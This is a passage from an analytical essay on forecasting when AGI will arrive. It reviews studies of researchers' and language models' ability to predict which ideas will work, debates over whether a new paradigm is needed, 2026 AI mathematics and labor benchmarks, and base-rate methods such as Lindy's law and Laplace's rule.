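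A change to the whole training objective is probably the hardest kind of advance to test at small scale. An agent that learned from its own experience, as Sutton proposes, would have no next-word loss to compare with a language model's. Researchers would have to compare abilities instead, and an early version might have too few to compare. They would also lack past runs of the same kind to help them judge whether its trends will hold at larger scale. Forecasters who expect AGI to come from refining language models can therefore learn a fair amount from small experiments, while those who expect it to need a new paradigm can learn much less.

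## How well researchers judge ideas before they are tested

When small experiments can't show whether an idea will work at scale, a laboratory has to rely on its researchers' judgement. Experienced researchers may see something in an idea that those experiments would not reveal, a skill often called *research taste*. If their taste were good enough, they could tell which ideas will work at scale before anyone tests them there, and the argument against forecasting when AGI will arrive would fail. In most attempts to measure this skill, people or language models predict results that someone else already has.

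### Choosing between two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and removed the results from their descriptions. The task was to predict which idea in each pair had done better on most of the benchmarks used to compare them. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, so they had been tested under roughly equal conditions.

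Twenty-five specialists in natural language processing looked at 45 pairs of research ideas from their own fields and predicted which idea in each pair would work better. Five specialists judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about chance. Counting only the best expert in each of the five fields raises accuracy to 60%, but this overstates how well those experts predict, because the study's researchers picked them using their answers on the same 45 pairs.

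The researchers also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a program that finds and summarises relevant earlier papers. This system got 29 of the 45 pairs right, or 64.4%. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, which included computer vision and robotics, it scored 77%. Leading models without this training scored close to 50%, even when given the same papers.

With only 45 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 63% for the experts and from 50% to 78% for the system, so the experts may have some skill. The pairs were also a difficult subset. Wen, Si and colleagues found that people were often misled by mathematically complex ideas that didn't work.

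The near-chance score may understate the untrained models' ability. The test showed each model every pair twice, once in each order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, while one that guessed once and repeated its choice would score 50%. If a model scored 50% but gave inconsistent answers on a fifth of the pairs, it would be right on 62.5% of the rest.

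The most demanding test used unpublished ideas, which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. The trained system predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method it was paired with, and was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got similar results from a much smaller model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 10,000 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1% on their own test, against 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. The trained model did better when the gap between the two ideas was large.

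But the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so the model did not have to predict the future. On the 2025 study's test set, which contains newer ideas, the best version scored 67.5%, compared with 77% for the trained GPT-4.1. On recent leaderboards outside language processing, no version reached 50%. The version that did best on both of these tests often gave poor reasons, such as preferring an idea for being "more recent" when neither description contained a date.

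Still, past papers evidently contain information about which ideas will work, and a model can learn some of it. The experts' poor score therefore shows only that specialists working quickly did not predict the outcomes, not that the outcomes were unpredictable.

### When experts agree

Many judgements about research have no result to check against, so evaluators compare them with other people's judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this with AI safety research proposals written by a language model, which experienced safety researchers scored from 1 to 5. At first, the researchers agreed on the better proposal only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed the proposals in pairs and when they said they were strongly confident. Keeping only pairs of proposals scored at least two points apart left 92 pairs, with about 77% agreement.

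Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 60% of these pairs, and almost every other model's score was within the margin of error of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Because there were so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so it is hard to tell whether one model judges proposals better than another. The human scores also have limits. A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

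Even a perfect score would show only that a model shares the experts' preferences, because the benchmark doesn't include results from carrying out the proposals. Experts can agree and all be wrong, as *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) found outside AI research. In an A/B test, a company shows different visitors different versions of a web page to learn which works better. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience predicted the results of 50 such tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, and no more often when they felt confident. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests.

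Yet their answers were strongly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.54. A group of n experts whose answers have correlation ρ provides about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. For these fifteen, that is 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8. Adding more equally correlated experts could never raise the number above 1/0.54, or about 1.85. A survey of thousands of AI researchers can have the same limit if they have learned the same assumptions about what works.

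Peer reviewers have an easier task than any of these experts because they can read the results. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them. Each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, so this much disagreement meant that each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. Wen, Si and colleagues cite a similar rate of agreement, 75.8%, for the 2021 conference.

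Two organisers of the 2014 conference, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, later checked the papers' citations. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they report that reviewers' scores correlated with citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. The reviewers could recognise weak papers but could not tell which of the good ones would be influential. Citations are a doubtful measure of importance, however. *TastyBench* raises this suspicion after reporting that language models were bad at predicting how quickly papers gain them.

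### Judgement with time and feedback

Researchers in a laboratory have more than nine minutes to judge an important idea. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 24 experts more realistic conditions. The experts first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. Each then directed a series of experiments on a problem such as choosing training data, while an AI wrote and ran the code. They could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. Language models attempted the same problems under the same limits.

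The researchers measured taste by how much compute someone needed to reach a given score. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best expert on each problem. The experts were better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

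Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the results of earlier experiments in the same series. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, on a scale where 1 is the typical change between experiments. Random variation between runs made an error below about 0.211 impossible. The best models' error was roughly halfway between these two figures. Some foresight is possible when a new experiment resembles earlier ones.

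However, the ideas in these experiments were familiar. A model classified the experts' final solutions and found that 20% followed a standard recipe, 72% combined published techniques and 8% modified a published technique. It found no component new to the literature in any solution, whether by a person or a model. Skill at combining known techniques may be a poor guide to whether someone would have recognised the transformer's promise.

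### Inventors who misjudged their own inventions

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI doubts that even the people closest to an invention can tell when it is near. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one.

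Yudkowsky thinks that forecasts of when AGI will arrive mostly reflect the feeling of not knowing how to build it, which is much the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. He also argues that the date depends on what the best-informed people know, which most experts don't, and that those who judge by how hard their work feels today forget that better tools will make it easier. He concludes that people can rarely predict with confidence when a major invention will arrive if it is more than a year or two away.

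Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered hesitantly. One said that no system would reach 80% on a test of language understanding on which the best score was then between 50% and 60%. Within months, a new method had reached about 70%. The forecast still held when Yudkowsky wrote about the panel, but it looked much less safe.

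The Wright and Fermi stories show that great expertise does not prevent large errors, but they can't show how common those errors are, because Yudkowsky chose them for being striking. He admits that people also said "fifty years" when the wait was that long. The forecast's value as evidence depends on how much more often people make it when an invention is far off. Suppose, for illustration, that inventors say "fifty years" 90% of the time when an invention is decades away and 60% of the time when it is close. Someone who began with even odds should then, on hearing the forecast, give a 60% chance that the invention is decades away (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)), so the forecast would be some evidence, though weak. Finding the real percentages would require the forecasts of inventors whose work took fifty years or never succeeded, and few histories record those.

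The same kind of selection affects a much larger study. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 4,760 scientific events from 2024 to early 2026. The best model picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time, but all the models were near chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. They also predicted later dates for advances than the actual ones, by an average of nine and a half months for GPT-5.4. But every advance they dated had happened by March 2026, so slower advances and failures were left out. A sensible forecaster who thought an advance might come in 2025, in 2030 or never would look too pessimistic on such a list.

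Not everyone made Fermi's mistake, either. Leo Szilard warned about nuclear weapons in the same year. Yudkowsky's reply is that in such cases nobody else knows in advance which expert to believe. That is a problem for governments and anyone using a survey, but a forecaster can still treat the disagreement as a reason not to rule out either outcome.

Judging whether an idea is worth pursuing is also different from predicting when it will succeed. Wilbur Wright was wrong by almost half a century about when people would fly, yet he kept working on the machine that flew. A researcher might be good at choosing methods and bad at predicting when AGI will arrive. Forecasting records are the place to check how well people have predicted the dates of AI milestones.

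Most of Yudkowsky's essay is about when people feel permitted to act. He describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm lets everyone leave without embarrassment, because each person knows that the others have heard it. Yudkowsky argues that no event before AGI will do the same, since experts will always be able to dispute what it means. That could be true even if some experts had forecast the date of AGI well.

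### Judging what will matter at scale

Picking the better of two ideas is much easier than finding an important advance among many candidates. In an invented example, 5 of 100 methods scale, and a judge ranks a method that scales above one that doesn't 77% of the time, the accuracy that the trained GPT-4.1 reached on an easier task. On average, 23% of the 95 failures, or about 22 methods, would still rank above any given success. At 64.4% accuracy, about 34 would, compared with 47 or 48 under random ranking. A judge with 77% accuracy could save a laboratory many experiments but could not identify which single method to back.

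The benchmark results in these studies also come from whatever scale the original researchers could run. In the earlier example of two methods whose curves cross, someone who perfectly predicted the result at 10^16 FLOP would reject method B, even though it is far more efficient with a million times as much compute. Predicting such results can replace a small experiment, but like the experiment, it can miss methods that are better only at larger scales.

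Researchers also don't usually learn what happened to the ideas they turned down, so one who wrongly dismissed a method like B might never find out. *rTaste* (2026) notes that some studies record predictions about many hypotheses but fully test only those that do best in a pilot, so nobody checks the other predictions at full scale.

Judging which methods will scale is a skill that is hard to learn and to measure. GPT-4.1 needed thousands of past results to become a useful judge of ordinary benchmark comparisons. Far fewer methods have had a fair trial at the largest scales, and companies keep many of those results private. A proper test would compare predictions that researchers wrote down before large training runs with the outcomes, and would include some methods they expected to fail.

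## Whether AGI needs an advance that has not been found

If developers already had all the ideas that AGI requires, forecasters would have less need to recognise good ideas early. The date of AGI would then depend on compute, data and engineering, whose trends forecasters can extend. If an important idea is missing, forecasters have to estimate when someone will find it, and they can't run a small experiment on an idea that nobody has had yet.

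### Three positions

Some people think today's methods are enough to reach AGI, given more compute and routine improvement. Amodei's "big blob of compute" hypothesis is a direct version of this view. In a less direct version, language models need only become good enough at AI research to find whatever is missing. Patel (2026) adopted this version in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030.

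Other researchers think that developers need one more major advance, but they disagree about what it is. Yann LeCun left Meta to build *world models*, systems that learn to predict the physical consequences of actions. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. In Seoul in October, he said that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. He accepts that language models are good at programming and mathematics, but says this is only because those fields involve predictable sequences (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆*, 2026).

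In *My AGI safety research* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes attributes human intelligence to a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which he believes is different from language models and more powerful. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that AI was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. He expected more compute to help, but doubted that it would bring leaps as large as those of the previous decade. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), his main complaint is that models generalise far worse than people. A new method should therefore generalise better, which might take one idea or several.

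Benson-Tilsen expects AGI to need several advances that have not been found. He thinks evolution's very long search found many ideas about how to build a mind, and that people have found few of them.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both used to work at Epoch AI, show that someone can expect a long wait without naming a missing idea. In a 2025 conversation, they estimated when economic growth would exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Erdil thought that most jobs depend on carrying out plans and adapting them, and that AI was improving much more slowly at this than at mathematics. His timelines have since become much shorter. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median for full automation as 2040. Erdil also sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more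 competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, also rejects the view that current methods are enough. He discusses the limits of today's systems in his recent articles on AI and mathematics, but does not say how many advances would remove them.

Many researchers agreed with the sceptics in early 2025. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. The survey predates the results of 2026. It also does not separate the three positions cleanly, because someone who expected AGI from language models plus a few changes in training could have given the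 same answer.

### From familiar tasks to novel ones

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Benson-Tilsen debated this with Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher. At the start, Demski thought there was about a 50% chance that AI able to improve itself rapidly and without limit would exist by 2029. Benson-Tilsen thought there was less than a 4% chance that the kind of work the leading laboratories were doing would lead to AGI by 2030.

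Benson-Tilsen suspected that confident forecasters were extrapolating from AI systems' record of mastering new tasks. In their view, systems still do much worse on truly novel tasks, but their successes seem to be spreading in that direction, so current research should soon produce systems that can handle novel tasks too. He wanted to know what justified that conclusion. If novel tasks require an ability that familiar ones do not, successes on familiar tasks are little evidence that systems will soon handle novel ones.

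Demski first pointed to the trend from GPT-1, which wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, to GPT-4, which performed like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, which performed like a graduate student in 2024. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at about the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would not be a coincidence, because the models learn from what humans have written. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

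His better argument was that laboratories had already changed their methods when one approached its limits. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. In 2022, with ChatGPT, OpenAI added training on human ratings, which raised the limit to answers that people can recognise as good, even if they could not have written them. In 2024 it released models trained to reason about problems whose answers a program can check. The limit then became whatever a program can test, which may be far above human performance.

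This supports a different induction from the one Benson-Tilsen attacked, one that extrapolates from researchers' record of repairing their methods and doesn't assume that any one method will keep mastering tasks. Benson-Tilsen agreed that technology often advances this way, but concluded that a steady rise in capability doesn't alone show that the next advance is close, because each stage may depend on a new idea. For example, suppose the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two to four to eight. Vehicles later became far more powerful, but only because people invented engines.

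They also disagreed about whether language models were creative at all. Demski cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, in which models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write its code. Benson-Tilsen thought the models were only attaching a name to concepts they already had. A child, by contrast, forms the concept of a chair largely unaided and learns the word afterwards. Demski worried that critics could keep redefining creativity as whatever AI cannot yet do.

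Demski had firmer evidence from the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. Some of their transformers have reached the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that this is still much worse than a person. Demski replied that the entrants had small budgets, and that if transformers were inherently unable to learn from so little data, they should not have reached even GPT-2's level. This is a fair argument against an absolute limit, but it doesn't show how much of the gap a larger budget would close.

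### Shortcomings nobody has named

Mateusz, who attended a live debate between the two, compared Demski's case to a game of whack-a-mole, in which a critic names a shortcoming of language models, Demski suggests a repair, and the critic names another. After enough rounds, Mateusz argued, Demski should expect more shortcomings that nobody has thought of yet. To be confident that superintelligence is near, Demski would need to understand intelligence well enough to anticipate all of them.

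Demski answered that this reasoning suits AI safety, where the first missed problem could be fatal. Capability researchers can try again whenever they fail, so they can keep solving problems until none are left. He added that they may not have to solve them all themselves, because models can take over once they are good enough at research.

Unlimited retries are a reason to expect success eventually, but the date depends on how many obstacles remain. Demski would give superintelligence at most a 10% chance by 2030 if training runs grew 568-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2030 and nothing else changed. Most of his probability therefore rested on changes of method that nobody had yet made. Laboratories had managed about one such change every two years, which left time for only one or two more before AI would have to speed up the research. After working through this, he lowered his estimate from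 about 50% to about 30%.

Whether Demski thinks current methods are enough depends on how the reader classifies the 2024 change in training. Readers who consider it routine will take him to mean that routine improvement may be enough, while those who consider it a major advance will take him to expect one or two more major advances.

Benson-Tilsen doubted that AI would even double the pace of the search, because he thinks extra effort barely speeds up deep insight. Demski thinks AI research has lacked labour more than ideas. A professor's plan for a thinking machine, for example, might take several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI could quickly implement and combine everything in the existing literature, people might find they already had most of what they needed.

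In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepts half of Demski's argument. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large training experiments. He says this will make it far easier to try out ideas but will not make the models "dramatically different in nature".

### Learning on the job

*Continual learning*, the ability to keep improving through experience after training, is one of the most frequently named missing pieces. Patel (2025) called its absence a "huge huge problem" after spending perhaps a hundred hours building tools to help produce his podcast. A model could begin to pick up his preferences during a session, but lost them when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has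 never played. He thought that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as quickly and easily as a person does.

In reply to Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that reinforcement learning might already resemble how people learn at work, which is by noticing when something has gone well or badly and adjusting. AI systems are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regards these as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also argued that the main obstacle to many useful tasks was something other than an inability to learn on the job. In programming, for instance, the models of 2025 failed on jobs that took a person three hours, too short a time for much learning.

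He also estimated that a human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10^27 FLOP soon, about 3,300 times as many. By these figures, developers would already have enough hardware for systems far beyond any human if an AI could learn as much from each experience as a top human expert, using no more compute than the brain does.

An *AI 2027* co-author replied differently, arguing that once AI can do the work of the best programmers, progress in algorithms will speed up, so an invention that seems likely in 2032 may arrive within a year of that point. Patel's November 2026 forecast relies on much the same mechanism. Neither man has to show that anyone has solved continual learning, only that automated researchers would solve it quickly. But both forecasts then depend on whether AI can automate that research before it can learn on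 the job.

### AI proofs of open problems

In 2026 AI began to settle famous problems in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list the disproof in May of an eighty-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September, and hundreds of further results from OpenAI in October. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. The night before, someone had asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years off, and he had advised against being sure. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann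 Hypothesis*). The organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the proof the day after the announcement (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

These results refute several earlier claims about language models, or at least the conclusions people drew from them. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a model that still got many long multiplications wrong after training on 50 million examples of arithmetic. A model without a calculator may still make such mistakes, but the mistakes were a poor guide to whether AI would do advanced mathematics. In 2025 Demski reported that when he asked models to prove a new theorem, they typically produced a plausible argument with a basic logical error, and that in newer versions the error was only harder to spot. He blamed the training, which rewarded models for seeming to do what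 he asked. Models can now prove new theorems, though the proof checker Lean helps by rejecting every faulty step.

The results also weaken the argument that models trained on human writing must stop at about human level, because no human had published these proofs for a model to copy. Demski was right that a change in training could raise that limit, at least where a program can check the answer.

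Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that we can learn much about AGI from it. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus believes that Claude could not have done it alone. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it. Biology and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which was a great achievement that didn't generalise to much else.

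The comparison with Deep Blue goes too far, since IBM built that machine only to play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers legal questions. But Marcus is right about the role of checking. In October he had written that OpenAI's results might be a real step towards AGI or might not generalize beyond mathematics, and that nobody could tell which because OpenAI had not described its procedure or how often it failed (Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*).

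Benson-Tilsen has a general reason for caution about such achievements. When a machine does something impressive, people conclude that it is more intelligent than they thought. They should also consider that the task may need less general intelligence than they thought. Applied after every success, this would protect his view from all evidence, so the predictions he made beforehand are more useful. He said that in the next few years language models probably would not do any of the following:

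- come up, on their own, with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of human mathematicians
- do insightful science on their own
- match the models of the time after training on 300 times less data (he later thought that 1,000 or 3,000 times might be a better test)

The Riemann proof does not refute the first prediction. A human guided it, and two days after the announcement Marcus had heard of no new concepts or techniques in it. The proof is about 60,000 pages long, so mathematicians may need some time to find out whether it contains any. Whether the year's other results count as insightful science depends on how much independence and insight one requires. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in August that babies still use data far more efficiently than language models do when learning language.

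### Paid work and reliability

Mathematics is a small part of the economy, so evidence from ordinary work matters more for most definitions of AGI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

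That is a serious problem for anyone who expected language models to keep failing at long practical tasks. In 2025 Erdil saw no clear trend in such abilities to extrapolate. He gave the example of Claude, which had needed about 72 hours to get through one cave in a Pokémon game. He now expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

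He may still have been right about the order in which AI would gain abilities. Erdil and Barnett argued that AI should find the skills nearly everyone has the hardest, because evolution has had the longest time to refine them. People differ enormously at chess and mathematics, which suggests that evolution did little to optimise either. An AI that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis but fails on more than half of a set of freelance projects fits this pattern.

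The index does not settle the dispute about continual learning. A freelance project comes with a brief and ends on delivery, so it does not show whether an agent would be better at the job after six months with the same client.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested reliability on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small error rates matter in long tasks because an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and never corrects a mistake completes a twenty-step task only 54% of the time (0.97^20).

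Occasional slips, rather than a missing ability, could explain the fall to 86%. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt would answer the same question correctly five times in a row about 86% of the time. The kinds of mistake are more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. That gives LeCun some support, although a model can misread a picture and still be able to predict how objects will move. The questions also came from ones that some model had already got wrong, so they test for weaknesses and don't represent ordinary tasks.

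### Open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would end in superintelligence. They also think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. This matters much more for forecasting economic growth than for forecasting what AI will be able to do.

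Patel and his critics disagree about which side of that chasm AI research is on. He infers from AI's success in fields with checkable answers that AI research will be automated, and much of that research does resemble such a field. Automated researchers could try thousands of changes to a language model in small runs. But small runs are a poor test of a new kind of system, and an early world model or brain-like algorithm might score worse than a language model on every existing test. Automated researchers that learned to improve those scores could make language models much better and still miss the advance that Byrnes or LeCun is waiting for.

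## Estimating the wait for an advance nobody can name

A forecaster who thinks AGI needs an advance that nobody has found can still estimate the wait. The simplest methods use little more than the pace of earlier advances and the time already spent searching for the next one. They are easy to apply, but each requires deciding what to count, and that decision often affects the estimate more than the choice of formula does.

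### Lindy's law

*Lindy's law* is the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about comedians' careers. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) uses it against people who say that AGI is too far off to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. He accepts for the sake of argument that it does, and asks how long the new paradigm should take to arrive.

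If t₀ years have passed since the last advance of the required size, the law gives

P(wait > t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Nine years have passed since the transformer. The chance of waiting more than nine further years for an equally big advance is 9/18, so the median arrival date is 2035. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance that the advance arrives by 2029. Alexander points out that this is about as soon as some people expect AGI from language models alone. But the wait could also be much longer, with a 25% chance that it lasts beyond 2053 and a 10% chance that it lasts beyond 2107.

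The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by assuming that he observes things at random moments. If a forecaster arrives at a random moment between two advances, the share of the interval that has already passed is equally likely to be any fraction from 0 to 1. If t₀ is the time since the last advance, the remaining wait exceeds t only when that share is below t₀/(t₀ + t), which is also the probability that it does. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

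In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) derives the formula in a way that suits research better. Suppose an advance has the same chance of arriving every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. For a yearly rate k, the probability of no advance by time t is e^(−kt). If k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum K, the average of these probabilities approaches 1/(Kt) as t grows, so doubling the total time halves the chance of still waiting. As years pass without the advance, the forecaster learns that the rate is probably low, although the search gets no harder.

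Both derivations assume that the forecaster knows almost nothing else. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, imagines a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday. Gott's rule gives her a one-in-three chance of living past 150, because it ignores what people know about human lifespans. Gott's 95% intervals have done well in tests on Broadway plays and world leaders, but they are extremely wide. For the next advance as big as the transformer, the interval runs from 12 weeks to 351 years.

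Alexander accepts this limit. In a companion post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), he recommends the law for "conditions of true ignorance" and admits he does not know what the assumed distribution means for AI. AI forecasters aren't that ignorant, since they know roughly how fast the field is growing and what researchers are working on. The law is therefore more useful for checking claims that a new paradigm must be decades away than for forecasting when it will come.

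### Choosing the last landmark

Alexander chooses his starting point by asking how much of today's technology AGI will keep. If the field went wrong with language models, AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer. If it went wrong with deep learning, AGI needs a bigger one, and he dates the last advance of that size to 2010. His list of landmarks also includes the multilayer perceptron in 1967, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024.

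| Last landmark | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years 4 months | 16 years | 38% |
| Multilayer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

Even without the perceptron, the median varies eightfold. The forecast therefore depends far more on whether reasoning models count as a landmark or a routine improvement than on any refinement of the formula. Informed people disagree about how to classify them, as the debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen showed.

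A forecaster could use the whole record instead of only the latest gap. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, recommend the formula

P(no event within t) = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

for S past events over T years, where the period starts with the first event. With one event it becomes Lindy's law. Alexander's four landmarks since 2010 give (1 + 10/16)^(−4), or 14%, for a decade without another, and a median wait of three years. Starting from 1967 instead makes five landmarks in 59 years and raises the median to almost nine. Keeping only the perceptron, deep learning and the transformer raises it to fifteen.

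The formula also assumes a steady rate, whereas the gaps between these five landmarks shrink from 43 years to 7, 5 and 2. Advances may be speeding up, but it is also possible that recent ones look larger now than they will in 2050 and that people have forgotten comparable ones from the 1980s. People may also have overlooked the next landmark in a paper from 2025, in which case the current gap is shorter than it appears.

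Hindsight also affects the list because Alexander collected the discoveries "on the road to modern LLMs", which includes only those that led to today's systems. Another advance of the same size may not be the one still needed for AGI. Suppose each has an even chance of being the right one, independently of the others. The rate of useful advances is then half as high, so nine years becomes eighteen in the formula. The chance of a useful advance within ten years falls from 53% to 36%, and the date by which that chance reaches 25% moves from 2029 to 2032.

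### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a similar rule in the early nineteenth century, with the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He assumed that an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening in each trial, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first trial. After N trials without the event, its chance in the next trial is 1/(N + 2).

AI researchers usually date their field from 1956, when a workshop on it took place at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as a failed attempt at AGI, N is 70 and the chance of success in the next year is 1/72. The chance of failing ten more times is

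71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves 10/81, or about 12%, for AGI within ten years.

Lindy's law with a starting point of 1956 gives 10/80, almost the same number, so the gap between 12% here and 53% in Alexander's calculation comes from what each calculation counts, not from the choice of rule. Laplace's rule, applied this way, counts the year of the transformer as a failure, just like 1957. Alexander's calculation assumes that the next landmark would be enough. Real progress towards AGI would be a reason to think 12% is too low, while 53% is too high if several landmarks are still missing.

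Laplace's rule has a serious fault of its own. Before any attempt, N is 0 and the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Tom Davidson gives the example of the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003, which by this rule had a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. In 1956 the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, or 99% if each attempt were a month instead of a year. After 70 years the choice of unit matters little, but the high starting probability still raises the estimate.

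### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to repair Laplace's rule. He defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then replaced the rule's initial 50% with a probability based on how hard such a project looks before anyone starts.

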